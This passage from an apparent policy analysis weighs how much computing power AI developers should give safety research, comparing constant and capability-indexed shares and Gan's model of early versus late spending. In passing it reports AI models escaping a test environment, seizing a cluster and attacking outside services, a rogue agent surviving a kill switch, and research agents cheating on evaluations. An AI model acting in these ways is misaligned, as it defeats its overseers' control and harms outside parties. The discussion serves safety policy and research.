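Better drafting would have only partly solved the pledge's lack of a named recipient. If OpenAI had named the teams or listed the kinds of work that counted, Altman's wider version would have been an obvious change. But OpenAI would still have had to decide how to count work that also improves its products, as must any developer that commits a share of its computing power to safety.

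OpenAI also did not specify how the share would be measured or what would happen if it fell short. Leaving out the measurement is hard to excuse, since a constant share needs no capability test. The senators could ask questions, but no contract or law required OpenAI to provide the 20 percent. The only penalty was to OpenAI's reputation, and the team's two leaders had already left by the time Fortune published its story.

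A better-worded promise would have avoided most of these faults. OpenAI could have written that in each quarter until July 2027 it would use at least 20 percent of that quarter's compute for superintelligence alignment, publish the result after an outside audit, and make up any shortfall in the next quarter. Executives could still have broken this promise, but outsiders would have found out within months.

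This version would have two problems that do come from keeping the share constant. It would give a team of about 25 people a fifth of the company's chips immediately, although OpenAI's plan needed most of the compute only once it had an automated researcher to run. The safety team would also have no particular event to cite in a budget meeting. A product team can say it needs chips now because its model launches in March, while a safety team with a constant share can cite only the company's promise. If OpenAI had tied the larger amount to a milestone in its models' abilities, the team could at least have cited that milestone.

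## The case for a share that rises with capability

A capability-indexed share would build such a milestone into the promise. In a hypothetical schedule, a developer gives safety research 10 percent of its R&D compute now, 25 percent once its systems pass a first trigger, and 50 percent once they pass a second. The first trigger might be that AI leads half of the developer's research work, compared with the quarter that Anthropic reported in September 2026. The second might be that AI can do that research without people.

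The table applies this schedule to the example developer, which uses 55 of its 100 units for R&D and starts with 5 of them in safety research. The last column uses Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute.

| Stage | Safety research | Capability research | Safety as share of all compute | Speed of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 5 | 50 | 5% | 100% |
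| 10% of R&D compute | 5.5 | 49.5 | 5.5% | 99.5% |
| 25%, after the first trigger | 13.8 | 41.3 | 13.8% | 91% |
| 50%, after the second trigger | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5% | 74% |

A developer that wanted to protect capability research could take the compute from customers instead. At the first trigger, safety would need 16.7 units, and customers would keep 33.3. At the second, safety would need 50 units to match capability research, leaving nothing to sell. Unless the developer's total compute is growing, the top step has to slow capability research.

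### Danger and capability

The argument starts from the claim that more capable systems can do more harm. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, cites an incident in July 2026 in which several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of their test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from a few years earlier couldn't have done this even if they had tried.

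Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI now make a similar argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the same month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*.

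Still, measured capability is only a rough guide to danger. A model can score higher on a general index by getting better at mathematics, and the Institute for Progress notes that such gains may not carry over to messier tasks. A model can also become more dangerous without its score changing if its developer gives it internet access or trains it carelessly.

A rising share makes sense only if the need for safety work grows faster than the developer's total compute, because a constant share already provides more compute as the total grows. Even a perfect link between capability and danger would not show that the need grows this fast. The Institute for Progress argues that it could, because AI that automates research could improve models much faster than companies improve their monitoring and controls. This is plausible, but nobody has good measurements of either rate.

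The case for a rising share also depends on more safety compute being able to reduce the risk at every level of capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that careful operation will be enough for future systems. If he is right, the proper response to the second trigger might be to stop training.

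### Spending before anyone understands the danger

If a developer spends early safety compute on the wrong problems, it also loses the revenue those chips could have earned from customers, which could have bought more chips for safety later. The Institute for Progress makes a related point about regulation, arguing that any policy on automated research should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. A small share that grows only when danger approaches comes closer to that standard than a one-third share from the start.

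David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and left after more than three years at the company, argued that fixing problems only once they emerge makes failures certain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He noted that nuclear power and aviation learned safety from disasters, but that a permanent loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown.

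Supporters of indexing can reply that a trigger can be an ability that comes before the danger, such as finding security holes without help, rather than a disaster. But choosing the right ability requires a fairly good understanding of the danger, and the reason for waiting was that nobody has that understanding yet. Someone first has to fund the research that tells developers where to put the triggers.

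This is a serious problem for a schedule that starts at zero and a smaller one for a schedule that starts at 10 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares that also combine an early floor with later increases. Once a schedule has a floor, its supporters and supporters of a constant share disagree mostly about how large the early share should be.

### Sparing weaker developers

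An indexed share also addresses the complaint that a constant share treats weak and strong developers alike, because it puts most of the burden on the developers with the most dangerous systems. Amodei's proposed law would similarly bind companies that build AI at or near the frontier and match their safety standards to what their models can do, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

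But weaker developers don't stay weak for long. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that a few months often separate the leading US companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A developer that devotes little compute to safety until it reaches the first capability trigger may have to more than double its safety work within a year, with a team too small to use the extra compute well.

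Leaders also worry that rivals will catch up while they slow down. Suppose two developers of equal size follow the schedule in the table, and the leader passes the second trigger when it is two months of normal-speed research ahead. The leader then works at 74 percent of its normal pace and the follower at 91 percent. The follower takes 2.2 months to reach the second trigger, and by then the lead has shrunk to about 1.6 months of research. After that, both work at the same reduced pace, so the gap stays the same.

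If the follower ignores the schedule and works at full speed, it catches up in a little under eight months. The leader therefore gives up only a modest part of its lead if the rule applies to both companies, but could lose all of it if the rule applies to the leader alone. The Institute for Progress also warns that enforcement only in the United States may put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

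### Costs that fall due only if danger appears

A company may also find it easier to accept a commitment that it might never have to fulfil. The record gives this political argument some support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted policies that require more safeguards as their models become more dangerous. None has adopted the one-third share, and OpenAI's large early pledge went badly.

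An indexed promise can give safety as much compute as a constant one. Suppose a developer's R&D compute doubles each year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 15. A constant one-third share gives safety 5 units. The table's schedule gives it 5.3 if the first trigger comes at the start of the third year and the second at the start of the fourth. But in the first two years, the constant share gives safety 1 unit and the schedule gives it 0.3. If both triggers come a year later, the schedule gives safety 2.7 units over the four years, and if neither comes, it gives 1.5.

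Investors may accept such costs more easily than companies fear. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying training of its next model, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and Amodei described earlier setbacks in launching models as costly.

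Developers may accept conditional commitments easily because they don't expect to have to meet them. Three-quarters of the safety compute in the first version of the four-year example is due in the last year, when the developer's systems are most valuable and its rivals may be closest. Developers can also miss a trigger, delay it or rewrite it.

### Three ways to write the rule

The illustrative schedule raises the safety share in steps at named triggers. Everyone knows in advance what each step requires, and a safety team can plan its hiring around it. The disadvantage is the size of the jump. At the second trigger, capability research falls from 41.3 units to 27.5, a cut of one-third, so a developer just below the trigger has a strong reason to stay there, or at least to appear to.

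*A continuous function of a capability score.* Suppose a developer scores 169 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that ptd gives for GPT-6 Astra, and uses 6 percent of its compute for safety. If the share has to reach 25 percent at 205 points, which is ptd's milestone, a straight line between the two gives

safety share = 6 + 0.53 × (score − 169).

Each point on the index adds about half a percentage point to the share. At 190 points the developer would owe about 17 percent, and if the line continued past 205, the share would reach 50 percent at about 252 points. An error of three points in the score would change the required share by only 1.6 percentage points, while under the step schedule the same error could mean owing 50 percent instead of 25. But the formula depends entirely on a general score, and two models with the same score can pose very different risks.

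*A share set by assessed risk.* The developer has to show, perhaps in a safety case that outsiders review, that its safety work is enough for the risks of its systems. Two developers with equal scores could then owe different shares, and a careful developer might owe less than a reckless one. This form comes closest to the purpose of the rule but is the hardest to write down. A team can estimate the compute it needs to test a model for a known ability, but not how much it needs to solve an unsolved research problem. The developer also knows most about the risk and has the most to gain from a low estimate.

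### The Institute for Progress proposal

The thresholds that Fist and colleagues recommend come from a longer report that the Institute for Progress published in August 2026. The month before, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The institute thought "pacing" could mean almost anything, so it defined the term as setting these thresholds and then giving developers that cross them incentives to move compute and talent out of the riskiest research.

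The proposal is a capability-indexed limit on risky research. Developers could use the compute it frees to serve more customers or build new applications, or to do research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by preparing society for them. The safety share rises only if they choose the research.

The choice of base matters here too, because a developer could meet a modest target for safety's share of R&D compute without running any extra safety experiments. Suppose the example developer crosses a threshold and moves 20 units out of capability research. If they all go to safety, safety has 25 units, or 45.5 percent of R&D compute. If they all go to customers, safety still has 5 units, but its share rises from 9.1 to 14.3 percent because R&D compute has shrunk.

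The institute would leave the details to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. CAISI would write guidelines on when the risk from automated research becomes unacceptable, how developers should then divide resources between capability research and safety techniques, and how they can make that shift while staying commercially viable. The institute also wants CAISI to be able to sign contracts with developers, which could include subsidised compute for alignment teams. The subsidies would increase safety compute without taking any from customers or capability research.

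Under the proposal, crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources. The institute doesn't argue that the automation of AI research justifies such a move now, and it doesn't ask anyone to commit to particular guidelines in advance. In August it found the evidence mixed. The research organisation METR had estimated that AI would do more than 99 percent of AI R&D tasks by 2032, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities.

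By November, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #194*, a new METR report on the acceleration of AI research had led many people to shorten their forecasts, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Thezvi thought people had changed their forecasts too much. But if even part of that change is right, a plan that starts with drafting guidelines may not leave enough time to agree on the thresholds, let alone to move people and chips once a developer crosses one.

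### Safeguards with no budget attached

The developers' own policies already use thresholds. In their 2025 versions, the three leading ones worked as follows.

| Policy | What triggers action | What the developer then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A model reaches a "Capability Threshold", for example in helping people make biological weapons or in automating AI research | Meet a higher level of security and deployment safeguards before releasing the model or training it further |
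| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Early-warning tests suggest that a model is near a "Critical Capability Level" | Follow a response plan, and release the model generally only after a governance body accepts a safety case |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in a tracked category | At High, release it only with sufficient safeguards; at Critical, pause training |

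All three policies tied safeguards, but not a share of compute, to capability. Requiring a safeguard makes sense where developers know how to build it. To stop people from stealing a model, for example, it's better to require good security than a security budget. The approach works less well where the safeguard doesn't exist yet. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required a fourth level of safeguards for its most serious thresholds but had not yet defined that level. OpenAI's policy listed robustness to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, without explaining how the company would achieve it. A share of compute can support research into a missing safeguard, although it can't guarantee that the research will succeed.

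On 7 August 2026, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures imply that Astra-class models went from about a quarter of the compute in the analysis to about a tenth, while the total fell by around 2 percent. Some of the freed compute may have gone to safety work on other models, but restricting one model does not require that, whereas a capability-indexed share would.

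OpenAI also began to monitor its riskiest work more closely, using a system that adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the system covered 30 of the example developer's 50 units of capability research, monitoring would take 6 units, more than the 5 the developer initially had for safety research. Monitoring uses more compute whenever more of the work becomes risky, without needing a formula. However, that compute goes to watching models rather than learning how to make them safer.

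The clearest duty to match compute to risk is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise that their management will oversee the resources for the people responsible for managing severe risks, and that these resources will suit the level of risk. These resources include computing power, staff, money and access to information. Teams that test models must also have enough compute for long test runs and repeats.

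The code requires compute proportionate to risk, but it doesn't set a percentage, a schedule or a capability level at which the amount must rise. It also directs the compute to people who assess and manage risk, which a company could do without supporting much research on open problems. Signing is voluntary, although a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. In practice, "appropriate" resources will be whatever amount the company can justify to the Commission.

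### The unscheduled increases of autumn 2026

In September, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI was moving 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety, citing Mark Chen, one of the company's research leaders. This would be a large increase for most developers. If the figure refers to all compute, the example developer's safety research would go from 5 units to between 10 and 15. If the added units came from capability research, safety would have 18 to 27 percent of R&D compute, and the upper end would pass the first step of the illustrative schedule. If the figure refers to R&D compute alone, safety would end up with 7.8 to 10.5 units, or 14 to 19 percent of R&D compute. As with the 2023 pledge, the amount depends on which compute the percentage refers to and on what OpenAI counts as safety.

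Anthropic's increase was in people and time. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it if its safety and security work hasn't progressed enough by then. Small-scale internal research continued, according to Mynavi News. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, also described a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

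Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference teams. More than 100 others were following, including senior leaders. Nolan reported that the earlier moves were indefinite. They took people from the work that makes models more capable, which a pledge to hire new people would not have done. But the transfers don't show how much compute moved with the staff, and security engineers who protect a model from thieves aren't doing safety research in the narrow sense.

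The most rule-like part of the announcement was a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that period, Anthropic won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable, but safety researchers can use it once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. This is a capability-indexed allocation of AI labour, since each advance gives safety teams a head start with the best available system.

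If Anthropic finished such a model every three months, the newest one would be off limits to capability research about 15 percent of the time. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which would raise that share to between two-thirds and nearly 100 percent. Capability teams could still use older models during the wait.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Mathur reported that it followed from Anthropic's decision to raise the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. This is some evidence that developers will give up more for safety as their systems become more capable, even without a schedule. But the company chose the timing and size of the increase itself. With a published trigger, Anthropic's staff, investors and rivals could have known in advance when the shift was due and how large it had to be.

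## Whether safety compute does more good early or late

The rising schedules in the last section rest on the belief that safety work is worth more once systems are more capable. Gan tested a version of this belief in a mathematical model and found the opposite, that a developer able to spare only limited compute for safety should use most of it early and then cut back. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which supplied the model's risk figures, argues that time is worth more late than early.

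### How the model works

Gan models the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. "Early" means just after coding is fully automated, not today. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for that automation. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over that time, and each better model speeds up research on the next one.

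Capability rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, slowly at first and then very fast. By the formula for arrival dates, it reaches 0.5 at about month 15. The rise from 0.5 to 1 takes less than three months but contains three quarters of the danger.

The calculation has four steps.

1. The developer splits its compute. "Full speed" is the starting split from the earlier examples, with 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety.
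2. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. Each month adds 0.086 × y(s), where s is the safety share and y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%).
3. Knowledge lowers the hazard, which is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard equals (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S). Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability around for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one.
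4. The monthly hazards add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, which gives 75 percent.

The function y(s) gives the speed of learning when safety receives a share s of compute, relative to the speed at 5 percent. Half of the learning at a 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because the developer also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share. If safety goes from 5 to 10 percent of compute, y rises from 1 to ½ + ½ × 1.41, or 1.21, so the developer learns about a fifth faster. Doubling the speed takes a share of 45 percent.

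Adding 0.69 to S halves every later hazard. At a 5 percent share that takes about eight months, and at 14.8 percent about six.

### Three rules with the same cost to customers

In the main comparison, Gan takes all the extra safety compute from customers and leaves capability research at 50 percent, so no milestone is delayed. Gan measures customers' services as the square root of their compute, multiplied by an allowance for better models. Each rule may take 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during the takeoff period, about two average months' worth.

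| Rule | Safety share | Customers' share | Services lost | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | None | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 11.5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve declining steps | Over a third, falling to 5% | Under a sixth, rising to 45% | 11.5% | 51.0% |

The two-stage rule switches when capability reaches 0.3, at about month 12 in the model, and the twelve-step rule reaches its 5 percent floor at 0.5, at about month 15. An "early" rule therefore gives safety a large share of compute for most of the period. The constant share lowers the value of customers' services by about 12 percent throughout, while the two-stage rule lowers it by about 27 percent for the first year and not at all afterward.

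Using more compute for safety cuts the risk by 17 points, which is most of the benefit. Using it earlier cuts the risk by a further 5.5 points, and using twelve steps instead of two stages cuts it by about one more. The two-stage rule uses slightly less safety compute in total than the constant share, because it sets aside the larger share while the developer's stock is small.

Timing also matters less as safety gets more compute. If customers give up 34.5 percent of their services, a constant share leaves a risk of 40.9 percent and the twelve-step rule leaves 36.0 percent. If they give up 69.1 percent, the two risks differ by only about one percentage point.

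Taking the compute from capability research instead would delay the end of the takeoff period, along with the benefits that a finished system brings to customers. If customers could use all the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end, taking it from customers loses less value at this budget. If they couldn't, slowing research loses less, and the best constant rule reaches 54.8 percent. Slowing research also becomes the better choice once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that the safety compute should come from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes compute for free users.

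### Where the 75 percent comes from

The decimal places make these probabilities look much more reliable than they are. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the lower risk of 40 percent all come from one worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered the numbers "for the sake of example".

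Gan also reinterprets the 40 percent figure. In the original example, the risk falls to 40 percent because outside assessors limit how much danger each company may create per month while the United States stays ahead of China. Gan treats the figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research still at 5 percent of compute, and sets the productivity of safety research to produce it. The calibration therefore assumes that a year of learning at the lowest capability level greatly reduces the risk, and anyone who doubts this has reason to doubt the result.

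Gan varied the inputs. If the pause brought the risk down only to 50 percent, the twelve-step rule would leave a risk of 58.1 percent instead of 51.0. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the constant share would leave 16.3 percent and the twelve-step rule 13.8. The early rule beat the constant share in every variation of the hazard figures, but none of these variations moved the pause later in the takeoff period.

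### Why early spending wins

Moving one percentage point of compute from customers to safety for a month does more for safety early on, when nearly all the danger is still to come and the resulting knowledge protects against it. Later, much of that danger has passed. The loss to customers also grows every month, because the developer has more chips and its models are better.

Gan turns this into a formula for the ratio of safety's share to the customers' share:

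growth of the ratio = 2 × growth of safety productivity − 2 × (current hazard ÷ hazard still ahead) − growth of compute + 2 × discount rate − growth of model quality.

If safety research is equally productive throughout, the only remaining positive term is the discount rate, which is small. The net effect of compute growth and discounting is then to lower the ratio by at least 10 percent a month, as long as neither share has reached a limit.

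Three assumptions do most of the work.

The case for spending safety compute early is weaker if methods stop working as models change. Some tools, such as better ways of testing models, may work as well in month 18 as in month 2, but a technique that stops a small model from lying may fail on one that reasons in a different way. Later research has less of this problem because it uses models closer to those its methods will be applied to.

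*Learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount.* At the end of the period, 5 percent of compute is eight times as many chips as at the start, but it produces the same amount of learning per month. A chip-hour of safety research in month 1 is therefore eight times as productive as one in month 18. The assumption is reasonable for experiments that have to run on the newest models, which take more compute to train and run, but less reasonable for work that researchers can do on small models. If learning grew with the square root of the amount of compute, compute growth would drop out of the formula, but the falling hazard and the improving models would still favour using compute early.

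In the model, danger ends with the takeoff period, so knowledge gained in the last month prevents almost no catastrophes. Gan's reason for this assumption is that a top-level AI still under control could help to align its successors. If some danger continues, the safety share should fall more slowly, but with constant productivity it should still fall relative to the customers' share.

A fourth assumption, constant productivity, matters most for the disagreement with the AI Futures Project. Gan calculates that the ratio could not rise at any point unless safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the takeoff period. Even that increase wouldn't be enough if much of the remaining hazard occurred at that point.

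Late spending also does less good because the final stage passes quickly. If the developer waited until capability reached 0.5 and then gave safety all of the customers' compute, safety's share would be 50 percent. The developer would learn about twice as fast as at a 5 percent share, but for less than three months. That would add about 0.27 to S by the end, compared with 0.66 from a year at 25.8 percent.

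A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), takes early spending further by letting the developer delay the takeoff. Under this policy, the developer first puts all its compute into safety and then follows its original development path. Because compute quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute to match the research pace that half would have given it a year earlier, which leaves the rest for customers and safety.

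With the same assumed productivity, the policy of this kind that reduces customers' services least spends 7.5 months on safety alone and cuts those services by 4.1 percent over five years. It keeps the monthly risk below about 1 percent and delays no milestone by more than a year. But no policy can do both if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, and Gan notes that nobody has measured its productivity in units of hazard.

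### Choosing a share before knowing how safety research works

A constant share has to work under whichever assumptions turn out to be true, so Gan looked for the constant split of compute that does best in the worst case across 13 versions of how safety research might work. Each split was judged by its extra risk compared with the split a regulator would have chosen if it had known which version was true. For the 11.5 percent budget, and assuming customers can use any compute that research frees at the end, the best split gives safety 14.5 percent and leaves capability research unchanged.

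| How safety research works | Risk at full speed | Risk with the fixed split | Extra risk from not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 points |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 points |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 points |
| Productivity triples over the takeoff period | 77.9% | 62.5% | 0 points |
| Half of early protection fades by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0 points |
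| Learning grows with the amount of compute | 59.2% | 35.2% | 0 points |
| Full danger continues after the takeoff period | 99.98% | 99.3% | 0 points |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 points |
| Learning grows with the amount, and safety work advances capability | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 points |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because when customers pay and safety work has no spillovers, a given share costs the same however productive safety research is. A larger share always lowers the risk, so a regulator would pick the largest one that fits the budget at any level of productivity. Someone drafting a constant share can therefore set the number without first settling how research works. The test doesn't help with choosing between an early and a late rule, since it included only constant rules.

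Spillovers change the answer because they reduce how much service customers lose to safety work. In the versions with spillovers, a fifth of safety compute also counts as capability research, so more safety work ends the takeoff period earlier and customers get the finished system sooner. The same service budget would then allow a larger safety share, but a regulator that didn't know about the spillover would miss the chance to set one. Detecting spillovers is a hard auditing problem.

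The table also shows that a robust rule can still do little to reduce risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, even the best split lowers the risk by only about one point.

### The case for late time

The AI Futures Project objects that a constant limit on the share of compute for AI research and development adds most of its extra time at low capability levels. It considers this the wrong time to slow down, because moving too fast is more dangerous later, when smarter AIs could also help with alignment and governance. It would prefer that outside assessors cap the risk each company may create per month.

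Gan's equations support the first complaint. If a developer halves the share of its compute that goes to capability research throughout the takeoff, the end of the takeoff period moves from month 18 to month 22.1. Of the 4.1 extra months, 3.7 come before the halfway point in capability. The second half, where most of the danger is, grows from 2.9 months to 3.3. By the time the slowed developer gets there, it has so many more chips that the smaller share hardly slows it.

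This complaint applies to safety shares that come out of capability research, including one-third of R&D compute when the developer doesn't reduce the compute that serves customers. A share taken from customers' compute adds no extra time, so it avoids the complaint.

The second complaint is a real disagreement. When Gan allows rules that also slow research, and the budget is large enough to make this worthwhile, the best rules slow it most at the start. An early delay pushes back every later milestone, so the developer knows more when it reaches each one, whereas a late delay leaves dangerous models in use for longer. The AI Futures Project would instead slow down at the end, because it expects a month of research with near-expert AIs to achieve much more than a month with earlier AIs.

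The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its preferred approach. Assessors might misjudge the risk or give in to pressure from the companies, and a limit on near-term risk may do little to encourage long-run alignment research. The paper also concedes that if rivals can easily steal or copy models, extra time at low capability may be good after all, because there is less to steal.

The model can be used to test roughly how much late productivity matters. The table compares three rules that all reduce customers' services by 11.5 percent. The falling rule is Gan's two-stage rule, and the constant rule gives safety 14.8 percent of compute. The rising rule gives safety 5 percent until capability reaches 0.3 and 21.4 percent afterwards. Gan doesn't report a rising rule, but its risk can be calculated from the paper's equations.

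| Safety research is... | Full speed | Falling share | Constant share | Rising share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout | 75% | 52% | 58% | 69% |
| Three times as productive by the end | 78% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| Ten times as productive by the end | 82% | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| Ten times as productive, but half of early protection fades | 90% | 82% | 81% | 84% |

The second and third rows follow Gan's convention of holding fixed the total that a developer would learn at a 5 percent share, so the only change is that learning happens later. The shares are the same in every row, and a rule tuned to each case would do somewhat better. The early rule loses all its advantage over the constant share when productivity rises about tenfold. The rising rule never catches up, because the developer has only about six months left after the switch. It would probably do better if the developer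 also slowed down near the end, as the AI Futures Project wants.

Capability-indexed schedules do badly in this model when their main trigger comes in the middle of the takeoff period. A schedule that reaches its top step when AI fully automates coding would count as early spending, so the result is not evidence against it.

### AI systems that do safety research

In 2023, the idea that later AI systems would do much of the safety work was a forecast. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August by Anthropic staff and collaborators, tested it on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

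For each problem, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared their scores. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor checked their code before each run. The experimenters also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

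The best methods reduced the target problem in all ten cases, including on a test the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The experimenters collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

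The comparison favors the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. For five of the ten problems, the winning method lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points, and this passed because the drop was within the margin of error.

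A smaller experiment is closer to what developers would need during a takeoff. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. The audit covered only the same ten problems.

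This supports the AI Futures Project's premise that better AI makes safety research more productive, at least for problems that researchers can already measure. But it also weakens the case for waiting, since agents that can do useful safety work exist now, and a developer could spend compute on them well before the takeoff period. The experiment also used very little compute. At half an hour for each of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, training took about 800 chip-hours, not counting the agents' own computation. A developer with a million chips could supply that in about three seconds.

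More compute would help only if developers had enough good problems to give the agents. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only in work that lasts for days, and studying those failures would take many long and expensive runs. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In that case, safety work would need more compute late in the process, and each chip-hour would achieve less.

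*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that late research may look more productive than it is, even if the AIs doing it don't deliberately sabotage it. It focuses on questions that have no clear test and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

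Errors like these are common in science, and later work usually corrects them. Alignment is different, they argue, because the correction might come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. They also expect the checking to get harder as agents produce more elaborate research.

If people become less able to check AI research as AIs become more capable, a developer that saves its safety compute for the most capable AIs would get many findings when they are hardest to check. It would need to develop better ways to supervise AI research before relying on the results. This is a good reason to use some safety compute early, even if late research is far more productive. How much is unclear, since developing those methods may need skilled people more than chips.

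Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing problems where public tests determine whether a fix works. A monitor still caught the agents cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting a method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

### What would settle it

Both sides put most of the danger near the end of the takeoff period and think safety research reduces it. They disagree about how much more a month of safety research achieves when AIs are smarter, and about how well knowledge from weaker models protects against stronger ones. A smaller question is whether a safety team needs a fixed fraction of a growing stock of chips or a fixed number of chips, and the AI Futures Project says little about it.

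Whether safety compute does more good early or late depends on how much a given amount of safety work lowers the hazard at each level of capability. Gan lists this among the quantities that must be measured to test the model's predictions, along with research compute, customers' use of compute and the pace of capability progress. Amodei has argued that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can use.

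A developer could get a first approximation by extending the Anthropic experiment. It could run the same kind of search with three successive generations of AI as the researcher and three as the model to fix, and give each team several compute budgets. Four comparisons of the results would bear on whether safety compute does more good early or late.

- If newer researchers close much more of the gap on the same model and the same budget, late research is more productive. A rise of less than about threefold over the takeoff period would leave Gan's answer standing.
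- If fixes found for the oldest model still work on the newest, early knowledge lasts. The 4.7-fold increase in size is encouraging, but the larger models were of the same era.
- If eight times the budget closes much more of the gap, the number of chips matters and not only the share.
- If newer models need much longer runs before their failures show up, each result will cost more compute later.

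A basic version would cost little by a developer's standards, and an outside institute could repeat it with each new release. However, it is hard to infer risk from test scores. A method that closes half the gap on a deception benchmark may not halve the chance that a much more capable system deceives its developers, and there may be no benchmark for the failures that matter most.

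## What counts as safety work, and how a share can be inflated

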